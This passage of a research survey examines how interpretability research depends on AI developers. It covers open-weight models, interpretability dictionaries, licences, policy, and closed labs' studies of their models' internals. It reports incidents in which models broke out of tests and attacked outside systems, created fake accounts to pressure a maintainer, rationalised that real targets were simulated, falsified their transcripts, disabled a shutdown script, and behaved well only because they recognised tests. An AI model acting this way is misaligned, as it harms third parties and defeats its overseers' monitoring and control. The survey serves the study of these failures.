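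In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026), who helped build OLMo, lists the open-weight models that have mattered most for research. All of them come from Meta, with releases from May 2022 to July 2024, or Alibaba, with releases from September 2024 to February 2026. The list is one person's selection and omits Gemma, but it fits Meta's later move away from open weights. Llama 4, released in April 2025, appears to be the last Llama model. Fortune (2026) reports that when Meta launched its successor, Muse Spark, in April 2026, the company did not release the weights and used the model mainly in its own products. In August, Meta's developer site still listed Llama 3 and Llama 4 alongside several Muse models, but no newer Llama.

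Meta then partly reversed course. It released a small open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, in August and announced Muse Spark Open in October in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026). Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them for each token. At one byte per parameter, it would fit on NDIF's eight-H200 machine, unlike Kimi K3. But *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta is keeping the more advanced Muse Wonder closed.

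Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* attributes the reversal to the rising cost of running AI models and to business customers who want control over the models they use. It does not give research as a reason. If this explanation is right, academics benefit from open weights when releasing them happens to suit a company's commercial interests.

Toolmakers had already switched from Llama to other models. The Fudan team built its first dictionary suite for a Llama model and its second, still called Llama Scope 2, for Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B. A 1.7-billion-parameter model also takes less compute to study, so Meta's retreat may not be the reason for the switch.

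### DeepMind's change of strategy

Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in early December 2025. The team had given up on reverse-engineering whole networks and would instead work on problems directly relevant to the safety of advanced AI. It would check its progress with proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for the real goal.

Its main example came from Anthropic. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0% because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for test awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. Dictionary-learning methods did not work better than this simple vector, despite years of work on them.

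The team was equally critical of its own work. It had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and judged them by how well they traded off reconstruction against sparsity, but in hindsight it could not say what a given reconstruction error meant for an SAE's usefulness. It learned much more from proxy tasks, such as its disappointing experiment with probes for harmful requests. It still considered SAEs useful for discovery, but not useful enough to justify the field's level of investment, so it lowered the priority of SAE research.

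Later that month, the same team released Gemma Scope 2, its largest suite. When announcing it, Google DeepMind acknowledged that it had "deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs" but hoped the suite would help the community. The team had probably done most of the work before it changed its mind. Academics received the best dictionaries yet from a group that no longer considered them a priority, so they had good reason to wonder whether it would release a third suite.

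Gemma 4 is the first test. Google announced it less than four months after Gemma Scope 2, and Neuronpedia's *Gemma-4-31B* page lists only one set of dictionaries, which Chanin released in June 2026. DeepMind has therefore probably not released an official suite yet, though it could have published one elsewhere. The delay is not yet unusual, since Gemma 3's suite came out about nine months after the model, and the same interval for Gemma 4 would end in early 2027.

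Outsiders began to fill the gap within about two months, but they did not cover most layers of the larger models. Among the 27-billion-parameter Gemma models, only Gemma 3 has transcoders for all layers.

The advice in the DeepMind post could make academics less dependent on such suites. The post recommends that researchers spend a few days on prompting, steering and probes before trying anything more complicated, and says simple methods suit people outside the big companies because these methods need less computing power and infrastructure. The team followed its own advice when investigating why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. White-box methods took a lot of resources to apply to a model of that size, so the researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it that shutdown took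 priority over its task, it always complied.

The post also advises researchers to work on recent models. It warns that GPT-2 small, toy models and models that researchers have deliberately altered may have quirks that will not generalise, and it sets a higher bar for projects that use them. A university group that followed both pieces of advice would need fewer dictionaries but newer model weights, which only developers can supply.

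Other researchers dispute the strategy itself. One commenter on the post argued that asking every project how it will be useful within ten years steers people away from the most important discoveries, since neither Newton nor Darwin could have answered that question in advance. The team says in the post that some of the field should do curiosity-driven work, though its members disagree about how much. It expects researchers to do too much anyway, because they enjoy it. Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, objects to compromising between understanding the model and improving a measure, and wants researchers to commit to one or the other.

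Academics also influenced the company. The post credits some of them, including Chris Potts of Stanford, with reaching some of its conclusions first. Potts co-authored AXBENCH, the benchmark on which simple baselines beat SAEs at steering. David Bau, who leads NDIF, commented on a draft of the post.

### How much academic work depends on one suite

This dependence is clearest in teaching. ARENA, a training course for people entering AI safety research, used the 2024 Gemma Scope models in its exercises, and Google DeepMind said the course would switch to Gemma Scope 2. Its students will therefore learn with dictionaries trained on one company's models, and may well keep using them afterwards.

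The available counts of published research don't show what share of papers rely on Google's or Alibaba's models, or what share could not have gone ahead without a developer's dictionaries. The NNsight survey recorded only the size of the models, and NDIF's list includes any paper that used its software, whatever the model. Examples of dependent papers are easy to find, but they don't show how dependent the field is as a whole.

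Some of the best examples also count against the idea that companies shape the findings. Chanin and Wilken-Smith's team used DeepMind's Gemma Scope to show that general latents silently miss cases, and Kantamneni's team used it to show that SAE probes rarely beat ordinary ones. DeepMind's choice of models determined which models these researchers studied, but they still found faults in its method.

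### What the licences allow

A researcher who uses a dictionary needs permission to use both the model and the dictionary, and their terms often differ. The table combines Lambert's survey of model licences with the terms of the dictionary suites.

| Model | Terms for the weights | Developer's dictionaries | Terms for the dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | Google's own, with use restrictions | Gemma Scope 2 | CC-BY-4.0 |
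| Gemma 4 | Apache 2.0 | None on Neuronpedia | – |
| Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | Apache 2.0 | Qwen-Scope | Qwen's own, with use restrictions |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot's own, with a revenue threshold | None | – |

Google put restrictions on the Gemma 3 model and almost none on its dictionaries, while Alibaba did the opposite. According to Lambert, Google reserved the right to restrict use of Gemma 1 to 3 remotely, but dropped such terms with Gemma 4. The most permissive combination would be Gemma 4 with a dictionary suite like Gemma Scope 2, but academics have no such suite for Gemma 4. Lambert adds that courts have not tested many of the unusual terms.

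Moonshot's licence terms have become stricter. The July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 only required very large commercial users to display the model's name, but the K3 licence adds a condition for companies that host the model for others (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). That condition could matter to a service like NDIF.

Moonshot AI's licence for K3 defines "Model as a Service" as giving outsiders access to the model that lets them meaningfully control its inputs, parameters or training data. If the licensee or an affiliate runs such a business, and their combined revenue from all sources passes $20 million in any 12 months, the licensee needs a separate agreement before using K3 "for any commercial purpose". Internal use is exempt only if the licensee does not make the model or its outputs available to anyone else.

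NDIF fits much of that description. Its users choose the inputs, edit the activations and can train small add-on matrices. They come from many institutions, so the internal-use exemption would not apply. The licence also counts all revenue, including tuition fees, and any large university takes in far more than $20 million a year.

NDIF's defence would depend on the words "business" and "commercial purpose", which the licence doesn't define. A free service funded by a research grant has a good claim to fall outside both terms, but the claim would weaken if the service began charging companies for access. A cloud company that offered to host K3 free for academics would also have a weaker claim. Interconnected observes that almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds the threshold, so such a company would have to show that its donation served no commercial purpose.

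The clause does not affect a research group that downloads K3 and runs it on rented GPUs for its own experiments. A shared service would be wise to get Moonshot's written agreement first.

### Government limits on Chinese models

Access to the strongest open-weight models also depends on the US and Chinese governments. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They compare these models to Huawei telecoms equipment, which spread because it was cheap and cost billions of dollars to remove. For their investigation, they requested documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

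One of the report's 12 recommendations is to bar Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). In its press release, carried by Targeted News Service, the committee also urges removing these models from "Federal Systems".

Read literally, neither phrase covers NDIF. The National Science Foundation funds it through a grant, which is legally distinct from a contract in the US, and its models run on a university's computers. The recommendation also has no legal force. But Congress could easily extend it to grants, since the 2018 law against Huawei equipment, which the chairs used as their model, restricts spending under both federal grants and contracts. Even a rule in the same words could be disputed, because the 2018 law concerns buying equipment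 and a university pays nothing to download weights.

If a ban did cover grant-funded facilities, NDIF would lose DeepSeek-R1, one of the four models on its June 2026 front page. The other three are Llama models from July 2024. If NDIF could host them, its users could still study newer American models such as Muse Spark Open or Amazon Ergo, but they could not study the Kimi models, which are the open-weight models closest to the frontier.

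Officials have so far not imposed a general ban. Mozilla wrote in September that Washington had debated one over the summer and decided against it. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. A 2025 bill would have banned federal use of AI systems controlled by foreign adversaries, but SecurityWeek notes that it made an exception for research.

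There is a good security argument for such an exception. In July 2026, Senator Tom Cotton asked the Commerce Department to ban Chinese models for agencies and contractors, partly because developers may hide backdoors in the weights and, he wrote, "auditing produces limited assurances" (Semafor). White-box research can improve those audits, because a probe can sometimes detect a hidden trigger that ordinary testing would miss. Researchers can do this work on a Chinese model only if they are allowed to run it. The chairs themselves recommend that the government evaluate Chinese models systematically.

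China could also cut off the supply of models. The House report says that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. This would not affect existing downloads, but few other developers could fill the gap quickly. By Mozilla's count, seven of the ten models with the most traffic on the platform OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese open-weight models.

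### Do the benefits outweigh the dependence?

Defenders of developer-built suites point to savings that no university could match, to results that different groups can compare, and to shared standards.

The savings are real for large models. Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data for Gemma Scope 2. At an illustrative price of two cents per gigabyte per month, keeping all of it for one month would cost

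$$1.1 \times 10^{8}\ \text{GB} \times \$0.02 = \$2.2\ \text{million},$$

or about a quarter of NDIF's grant for four years. But a university can avoid this cost on smaller models by generating activations during training, as the Fudan team's software does for Llama-3.1-8B. It is the step from 8 to 27 billion parameters, at every layer and site, that academics have left to a company.

Two groups that use the same dictionary can check each other's work directly, but a finding they share may still be an accident of one training run, since a different random seed can give different latents. A result that holds on both Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, as Kantamneni's main findings did, is therefore much stronger evidence than one that several groups repeat on Gemma Scope alone. For this reason, adding a second independent suite helps the field more than expanding the first.

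Shared standards have a worse record. Researchers inside and outside the companies compared dictionaries by reconstruction and sparsity, and DeepMind now says this slowed its own progress. A commenter on its post, who had doubted the approach for years, said it dominated for so long because the field deferred to a few admired researchers. Deference is hard to measure, but the shared metrics did make it easier for many groups to pursue the same goal without asking whether it was the right one.

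Academics who want more independence can work on fully open models. Lambert lists seven such releases, from BLOOM in 2022 to Olmo 3 in November 2025. But the dictionaries available for Olmo 3 cover only a few layers, so a group that uses it may have to train its own dictionaries.

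## What do closed laboratories do with the internals of their own models?

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI can run every experiment described so far on both the models they sell and their unreleased models. Their publications about this work give outsiders an idea of what research they could do with the same access.

### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly tried to explain neural networks completely, by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that over the past year the team has come to favour research likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, a shift much like the one Google DeepMind's team made earlier.

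The team does white-box monitoring, which inspects activations for misaligned behaviour that the model does not put into words. It also looks for the causes of unwanted behaviour that has already happened, and does basic science on how models think and how their training generalises. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (April 2026), for example, the team found representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and showed that they influence what the model writes.

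The Jacobian lens, which reads out concepts from a model's intermediate layers, also comes from this basic research. It averages gradients over many token positions, and some positions are noisy enough to spoil the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version in *Circuits Updates*. It sorts each layer's activations into clusters, fits a separate matrix to each cluster, and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings. They released the code and an online demonstration on the open-weight Qwen3.6-27B, so academics can use the method, though not on Claude.

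One reason for the change of course is that Claude and other models have attacked real people's systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and developers need to find out why. Another is that models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. A monitor that reads only text cannot detect an unwritten plan, but the activations must still carry it in some form.

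### What Anthropic found inside Claude Mythos 5

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into outsiders' systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a secret from a fictional company's network. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside machines installed it. One of those machines leaked credentials, which the model used to get into a security company's database.

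In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly called the internet a simulation. Anthropic took this more or less at face value in July and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It later decided that it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said, and it looked for other evidence, including the model's activations.

Its main tool was a natural language autoencoder (NLA), a pair of language models trained to describe an activation in words and rebuild the activation from the description. In its reasoning for 234 actions, the model explicitly called the environment simulated. For 44 of these (19%), the NLA described something real, although nothing in the surrounding text did. At one point the model wrote that it was at a simulated payment page, while the NLA described a real one that had just loaded.

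Anthropic also used the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word. Words such as "probably" and "perhaps" scored highly at 11.6% of token positions in sentences that described the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2% in comparable text. The difference is in the same direction but small.

Anthropic then paused the transcript at various points, asked the model about its actions, and applied the NLA to its answers. In 103 of 2,430 answers that called the actions harmless and the environment simulated, the NLA consistently described the model as rationalising. Anthropic's innocent explanation is that the model was writing an argument for carrying on, so the NLA may simply have described the text.

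The team added a comparison for a second model, which was unreleased and attacked strangers' servers. The NLA indicated rationalisation in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said that it would not attack a real target and then carried on. The team found no reliable signal in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. This comparison is weak if it rests on the 15 remaining answers to the same question, because a rate of 10 in 210 would give about an even chance of finding none among 15.

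Anthropic calls the internal evidence inconclusive on its own and "weakly suggestive" that the model's statements did not fully match its internal state. NLAs sometimes invent things. The 19% also has no comparison figure from a run in which the environment really was simulated, so it's unclear how often the NLA mistakenly describes something as real.

Tests that changed only the text gave clearer results. When the team showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the incident one at a time, the copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment in about 1% of its actions.

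The team also replayed the transcript from just before the model committed to its plan. When they added signs that the internet was real, the share of replays in which the model said it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. Only a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package as planned, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

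Anthropic therefore concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue. This kind of bias also misleads monitors that read reasoning. When Anthropic tested its new offline monitors on the incident, they judged from the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught the behaviour.

Anthropic searched its training records to find out where the bias came from. It found biased reasoning in transcripts from reinforcement learning, but the rate did not rise during training, which suggests that the training tasks did not directly reward it. Adding more training environments designed to teach aligned behaviour reduced the bias on a separate evaluation. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause.

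### The same model without access to its internals

The UK AI Security Institute investigated a similar incident from July 2026, when Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project during one of the institute's tests and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs.

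Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, relied on the model's full written reasoning, its answers to questions and edited transcripts. They edited the summary that the model uses to keep track of its earlier work, inserting up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With all 16, the model still attacked in every sample, although when asked it usually said that attacking would harm a real person. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

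The institute's diagnosis, "motivated reasoning", is much the same as Anthropic's. Its investigators reached it without relying on activations, so describing the fault did not require internal access. But they had more access than ordinary users, including unsummarised reasoning and models with the cybersecurity filters turned off.

They suspect the cause was training that favoured completing tasks, but say they lack the training information and experimental data for a high-confidence explanation. They also could not tell whether newer models are better aligned. In 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver a malicious payload in 60% of samples, while Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%. But the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to recognise that they were in an alignment test, and may have behaved well only for that reason.

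A developer can investigate this second question directly by suppressing the model's test awareness, as Anthropic did with a steering vector for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but an outsider cannot run that experiment on Mythos 5.1.

### An audit before release

Anthropic has also used internals to audit a model before release. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, applied NLAs during the audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In some cases, the model's activations indicated that it was being evaluated, although its outputs did not mention this. Someone reading only the outputs would have had no reason to discount the model's good behaviour in those tests.

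This evidence is stronger than the NLA readings from the incidents, because the team checked its case studies with independent methods, including other interpretability techniques and changes to the prompts. The result shows that a model can be aware it is being tested without saying so. The team published its training code, along with trained NLAs for several open models. Academics can therefore look for the same behaviour in those models, but they cannot repeat the audit of Opus 4.6.

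### Probes on Gemini

Google DeepMind uses activations for the more routine purpose of spotting people who try to misuse Gemini. A probe suits this job because it uses activations that the model has to compute anyway, so it adds much less computation than having a second language model read every conversation.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that existing probes fail when real use differs from the training data in certain ways. Probes trained on short inputs did especially poorly on long ones. For example, if a probe averages its scores over all tokens, a harmful request of 100 tokens supplies half of the scores in a 200-token prompt but only a thousandth of them in a 100,000-token prompt. Using the highest score instead avoids this problem, but gives a long, harmless document many more chances to trigger a false alarm. The team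 designed new kinds of probe that cope with long inputs, and its findings informed the probes that Google deployed on public versions of Gemini.

Academics could develop the same designs on open-weight models, but they don't know what inputs a deployed model receives, and those inputs determine whether a probe works in practice. Google has plenty of such inputs. Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that the company analysed a million coding-agent tasks and used the findings to build a live monitor for its Gemini Spark agent. Most of the incidents flagged so far came from agents misunderstanding instructions or pursuing a goal too aggressively.

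### An incident that nobody seems to have studied from inside

Companies don't always use the access they have to their models' internals. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. In the blog post *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) points out that the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" appear in neither the 91-page report by the evaluation group METR nor OpenAI's own 51-page report. Someone at OpenAI may have examined the model's internals without publishing the results, but neither report gives any sign of it.

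The investigators relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents wrote, which were not entirely trustworthy. The agents had researched how to falsify their own transcripts, and METR found small successful falsifications in about 7% of those it evaluated. METR could not send new prompts to the main model involved, a research model that OpenAI did not intend for production, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either.

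Henry thinks this was partly because the tools are immature, and cites Google DeepMind's view that most existing techniques struggle with large models that act as agents over long chains of reasoning. Anthropic's cautious use of NLAs supports his explanation. Despite full access to Mythos 5, Anthropic trusted the model's written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions more than its own readings of the activations.

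### What only the developer has

Closed developers withhold more than activations. The table gives an example of each kind of thing they withhold and the nearest substitute available to academics.

| Held by the developer | Example | Nearest substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Activations of a deployed model | NLA readings of Claude Mythos 5 | Activations of an open-weight model |
| Checkpoints from its training | The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 behind the fourth incident | Checkpoints of fully open models, such as OLMo and Pythia |
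| Training environments | The reinforcement learning tasks that Anthropic examined for a cause of biased reasoning | Environments that researchers build themselves |
| Real usage data | Google's million coding-agent tasks | Public collections of conversations |
| Unreleased models | The research model in the OpenAI incident | None |

An open-weight model is a partial substitute for access to a closed model's activations, checkpoints and training environments. A university group could train an open model on tasks that reward finishing by any means, save checkpoints, and watch whether biased reasoning develops. If it did, the experiment would show that such training can cause the behaviour, but not that it did so in Mythos 5, because that depends on what Anthropic trained the model on.

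Researchers also can't use one model's checkpoints to study a particular incident involving another model. The early version of Opus 4.6 never called its environment simulated and repeatedly tried to abandon its task. Anthropic can compare this version with later ones to see which stage of training produced each behavior.

Public conversations can partly replace usage data for studying how people chat with a model, but they reveal little about organised misuse, which the company that serves the model is best placed to notice. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas including influence campaigns, surveillance and fraud. An academic who runs an open-weight model on a university server sees none of this activity.

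No open-weight model can replace an unreleased one in research, because the behaviour of interest may appear only in the unreleased model. Anthropic's internal research model was about as capable as Mythos 5. The company described how it behaved, but outsiders cannot query it or read its activations.

### How far outsiders can check this work

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies, which decide what to investigate and what to publish. A company may be less willing to publish an audit that went badly, and outsiders have no list of unpublished audits. A company's account can also change. In the Mythos 5 case, the public had only Anthropic's July explanation for more than a month, and the company later revised it.

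In September, Anthropic released the full Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can check Anthropic's interpretation of the model's words. It also signed an agreement giving METR access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation. But an outsider with the transcript cannot recompute the activations or run the missing control for the 19% figure, because both require the model's weights.

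## Do findings on open models hold for closed ones?

Outsiders cannot read the activations of Claude or GPT, so academics study open models and hope their findings also hold for closed ones. In four cases, researchers have used the same method, or found the same mechanism, in both a closed model and open ones. These cases are the best available test of whether findings carry over, although in all four the closed-model work was published first.

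### Attribution graphs on Claude and Gemma

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps that lead a model from one prompt to its next word. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) presents such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. One of the prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

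To make a graph, researchers first need transcoders, sparse networks that imitate the model's MLPs. Anthropic trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million latents. Researchers then run the prompt with the transcoder in place of the MLPs. They keep the attention patterns fixed and add the transcoder's error back at each layer and token as an "error node", which nobody can interpret.

With attention and the model's rescaling steps fixed, each latent's pre-activation is a plain sum:

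$$a_j = b_j + \sum_i A_{ij}$$

Here $b_j$ is a constant and $A_{ij}$ is the direct effect of node $i$, which can be an input token, an earlier latent or an error node. One gradient calculation from latent $j$ gives all of its $A_{ij}$ values. Repeating this for the other latents and the most likely next words fills in the graph.

The full graph is too dense to read, so software removes the nodes and links that contribute little to the answer. The researchers then look at the texts that activate each remaining latent, label it, and group latents with similar roles. In the Dallas graph, latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas, and latents for "capital" activate latents that push the model to name a capital. Together they produce "Austin". The model also uses a shortcut that skips Texas.

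The graph describes the replacement model, so the last step is to test it on the original. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas latents, the Texas latents weakened but the latents for naming a capital barely changed. When they suppressed the Texas latents and activated California latents found with a prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento".

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library that does all this for open models, and repeated the Dallas experiment on Gemma 2 2B with a transcoder of 2.5 million latents. They found Texas latents there too. When they reversed these and strengthened the California latents, the probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" had 30%. They also reproduced a result about language. Gemma normally continues a Spanish prompt about Michael Jordan's sport in Spanish, but it switched to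 English when they suppressed its Spanish latents.

The results match closely, but the Gemma study is not an independent check. Two of the library's four authors had led the Anthropic work, the other two were on an Anthropic fellowship, and they chose examples they already knew worked on Claude. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are successes. Hanna and colleagues give no such figure for Gemma. The two studies therefore show that the same two-step mechanism can occur in a 2-billion-parameter open model and in a commercial one, but not how often either model uses it.

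The library came with transcoders for Gemma 2 2B, a 1-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. Gemma 2 2B runs on the free GPUs of Google Colab. Neuronpedia reports that a later version added Gemma 3 and works with any model in the Transformers library, though someone still has to train the transcoders.

### The misaligned persona in GPT-4o, Llama and Qwen

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. After training on insecure code, for example, some models named Hitler as their ideal dinner guest. OpenAI researchers traced the effect in GPT-4o to a few latents for undesirable personality traits, such as toxicity and sarcasm.

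Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, looked for these features in the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They started before they learned of OpenAI's similar work, which makes the agreement between the two studies more convincing. Their design differed from OpenAI's in several ways.

| | OpenAI | Arditi and Chen |
|---|---|---|
| Model the SAEs were trained on | GPT-4o, base version | Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, chat versions |
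| Latents per SAE | 2.1 million | 131,072 |
| Training text | Pretraining data only | About 70% pretraining data, 30% chats, 0.5% misaligned examples |
| Training tokens | About 100 billion | 500 million |
| Where they measured the change | Average over the whole prompt | Last token before the answer |

They fine-tuned each model on bad medical advice and calculated how its average activation had changed. They found the 200 latents whose directions best matched the change. To see which mattered, they steered the model with each latent and gave it 32 multiple-choice questions, such as whether to return a lost wallet. Finally, they picked ten latents per model by hand, with help from descriptions and ratings written by Claude.

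One of Llama's ten latents activates on jailbreak prompts that ask the assistant to play an evil character. Steering with it made the model output a wish for a nuclear meltdown. Qwen's ten include latents for sarcasm, cruelty and fictional villains such as Sauron. Switching off each misaligned model's ten latents significantly reduced the rate of misaligned answers, though not to zero, and the answers stayed coherent.

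The general finding therefore holds in models from three companies, though the latents that mattered were concentrated around layers 7 to 11 in Llama and 11 to 15 in Qwen. Researchers matched latents across models only by what the latents respond to, which does not show that they serve the same function.

Fine-tuning on good medical advice also strengthened many of these latents, though less than bad advice did. Arditi and Chen suggest, with very low confidence, that chat training strongly suppresses the latents and that any further training partly undoes this.

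OpenAI's later study, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, found a second group of latents that appear to protect against misalignment. Several of these relate to explaining things or giving advice. Arditi and Chen could not have found such latents because they examined only those that fine-tuning had strengthened.

The result is fairly stable within each model. When Arditi and Chen repeated the fine-tuning with three random seeds, 145 of Llama's top 200 latents and 158 of Qwen's appeared in all three runs. All ten selected Llama latents appeared every time, but only five of Qwen's selected latents did.

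### Natural language autoencoders

The natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic used on Claude Mythos 5 and Opus 4.6, consists of two models made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives the activation in place of one token of its prompt and writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the error

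$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2, \qquad z \sim \mathrm{AV}(h)$$

where AV is the verbalizer and AR the reconstructor. Nothing in this formula requires $z$ to be readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that some early runs degenerated into garbled text that still gave good reconstructions. They avoided this by first training both models on text summaries written by Claude.

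The method reconstructs activations about as well on an open model as on Claude. The Claude NLAs explained 60–80% of the variance in activations, and one for Gemma 3 27B explained 71%. The main training stage for the Gemma NLA took a day and a half on 16 H100s, or 576 GPU-hours, which would cost about $1,700 at the illustrative price of $3 per GPU-hour used earlier. Researchers can also use existing NLAs for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B for free through Neuronpedia, with a limit of 120 requests an hour (Lin and Chanin, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders*).

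Good reconstruction does not show that the descriptions are true. A fairer test is whether they reveal a secret the model is known to have. *Taboo* models are fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used twelve of them, made from four open models and the words "moon", "ship" and "snow". The verbalizers were not retrained for the fine-tuned copies, and their descriptions named the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) instead described the difference between each fine-tuned model's activations and the original's, and recovered the word for most of their taboo models.

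These experiments suggest that an NLA still works after moderate changes to the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues observed that an NLA built from one version of Claude also appeared to work on its pretrained version and other offshoots, although they did not study this carefully. In the taboo test, however, a verbalizer might guess "moon" from hints in the text without reading a hidden thought.

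A study by Anurin, described in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), gives more reason for caution. It found that the released NLAs largely summarise the text the model is reading. Another model's reconstructor could still use the descriptions, though with a loss equal to 20% to 60% of the gain from the reinforcement learning stage. Much of what the descriptions contain is therefore common to both models, and may reflect the text more than either model's thinking.

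### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens lists the words that an activation makes a model more likely to say, either immediately or later. It refines the logit lens, which reads an intermediate activation as if it were the model's final one. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, corrected for the processing in between by measuring how a small change in the residual stream at layer $\ell$ changes the final layer:

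$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

They averaged this over token positions $t$ and $t'$ and over 1,000 texts. To read an activation, a researcher multiplies it by $J_\ell$ and then converts the result into word scores as the model does in its last step.

On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens revealed concepts that the model used but did not write. For example, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" while the model counted to five. When the team suppressed the part of the activations that the lens reads, the model still wrote fluently but did poorly at complex reasoning that it did not write out.

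Anthropic asked an outside researcher to review its global workspace paper and shared a draft in advance. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* reports that the reviewer and two colleagues reproduced several of the findings on the open-weight Qwen 3.6 27B, averaging over only 25 texts. The team also built a lens for a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model in about an hour on eight H200s, or roughly $24 of GPU time. It seemed to work reasonably well, but they did not check it closely.

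Not every detail matched between Claude and Qwen. To complete "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", a model might first represent France and then Paris. On Claude, swapping the representation of France in the middle layers changed the answer much more than swapping that of Paris, which is good evidence that the two steps are separate. On Qwen, the two swaps were about equally effective for some of the prompts the reviewer examined, so the evidence is weaker.

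The Qwen team also found, as Anthropic had not reported, that the lens showed Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" on ambiguous sentences, such as a line of prose that turns out to be poetry. Steering the model against these tokens made it worse at working out the context. The reviewer suspects that models with mainly English vocabularies have the same representation but no single token for the lens to show. Looking for it in Claude would require access to Claude's activations.

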